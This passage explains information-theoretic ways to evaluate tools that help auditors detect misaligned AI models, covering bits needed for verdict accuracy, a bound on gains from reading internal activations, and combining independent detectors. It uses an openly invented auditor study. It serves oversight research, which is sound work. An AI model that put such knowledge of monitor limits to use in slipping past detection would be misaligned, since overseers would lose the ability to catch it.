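If a tool doesn't improve auditors' decisions, evaluators can't tell why from the value of the verdicts alone. The tool's output may contain too little information about misalignment. Anwar and colleagues calculate the minimum information needed to answer a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely: 0.12 bits for 70% accuracy, 0.53 for 90% and 0.92 for 99%. If half the models in a test set were misaligned and the tool's output carried only 0.3 bits about whether each one was, no auditor could reach 90% accuracy from that output alone, even with more training in how to read it.

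Another possibility is that the auditors already had the information, which conditional mutual information can test. Anwar and colleagues prove that if an ideal monitor already has the prompt and chain of thought, also reading the model's internal activity can raise its accuracy by at most √(2I), where I is the extra information, in nats, that the activity provides about the property. This bound is useful mainly when I is extremely small, since even 0.001 nats would allow an improvement of up to 4.5 percentage points.

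Information may also be lost between the tool and the verdict. In the invented study of auditors, the ideal reader's verdicts carry 0.76 bits about the test models, compared with 0.37 for the auditors who used the tool and 0.21 for those who didn't. If the notes of the auditors who used the tool carried nearly all of the 0.76 bits, those auditors would have noticed the right evidence but drawn the wrong conclusions from it, and the company could give them better guidance. If the notes carried no more information than the verdicts, the auditors probably missed the evidence, and the company could make the tool's display clearer.

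Measuring bits can also show that a tool with no value alone might be useful in combination with others. At a loss of 5, the sensitive detector is worth nothing alone, although it carries 0.033 bits. Suppose a second detector has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently. If both flag a model, the chance that it is misaligned is about 77%, well above the overseer's threshold of 16.7%. Holding a model back only when both detectors flag it is worth about 0.04. A company that tested each detector separately and kept only those with a positive value would have discarded both.
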